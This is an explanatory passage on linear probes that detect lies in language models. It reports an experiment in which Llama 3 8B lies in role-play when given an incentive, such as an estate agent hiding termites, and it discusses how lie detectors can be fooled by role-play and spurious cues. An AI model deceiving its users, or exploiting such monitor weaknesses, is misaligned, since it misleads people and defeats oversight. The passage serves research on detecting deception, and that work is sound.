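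Bürger and colleagues tested whether directions found from simple facts detect lies in role-play. They gave Llama 3 8B a set of 26 scenarios, each with and without an incentive to lie. In one scenario, an estate agent answers a buyer's question about insects in a house. In one version the house has no infestation, and in the other it has hidden termites and the agent urgently needs to sell it. The model denied any problem in both, so the first reply was honest and the second was a lie.

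The researchers collected 208 replies and kept the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful ones. They had trained the probes only on affirmative and negated factual statements:

| Method | Accuracy on new topics | Accuracy on role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using t_G and polarity | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| CCS | 84.8% | 73% |

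*Averages over repeated training runs. In role-play, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points for logistic regression and 12 for CCS.*

Logistic regression was the most accurate method on new topics but lost more than 15 points in role-play, so a test on similar statements can give the wrong ranking of methods. The best two methods carried over well. Since the two replies about insects are almost the same, a probe that distinguishes them must use information from the prompt, which is a useful kind of context sensitivity.

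The experiment doesn't show that the probes detect dishonesty, because the lies were also false statements in their scenarios. A probe that tracks only truth would do equally well. To separate dishonesty from falsehood, researchers would need to test the probes on honest mistakes and misleading truths. The prompts also differ in whether they mention a motive, so a probe could respond to that. The reported accuracy excludes half of the replies, including the ambiguous ones.

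Another approach is to contrast honesty with deception. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on texts with instructions to be honest or deceptive. These probes don't rely on every lie being false, but they may learn to recognise the instruction, and a model can deceive someone without being instructed to. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies role-play and spurious correlations as weaknesses of lie detectors, and both could affect these probes. A character's lines can be false without the model deceiving its user, and an instruction to deceive can change a reply's style as well as its honesty.

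For monitoring, the rate of false alarms matters as much as the share of lies detected. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are lies, and a detector catches 94% of them but also flags 6% of the honest replies. It flags 94 lies and 594 honest replies, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would flag about 10 honest replies, and roughly nine alarms in ten would be correct. Accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of lies and honest replies doesn't show how many of a detector's alarms would be correct in use.
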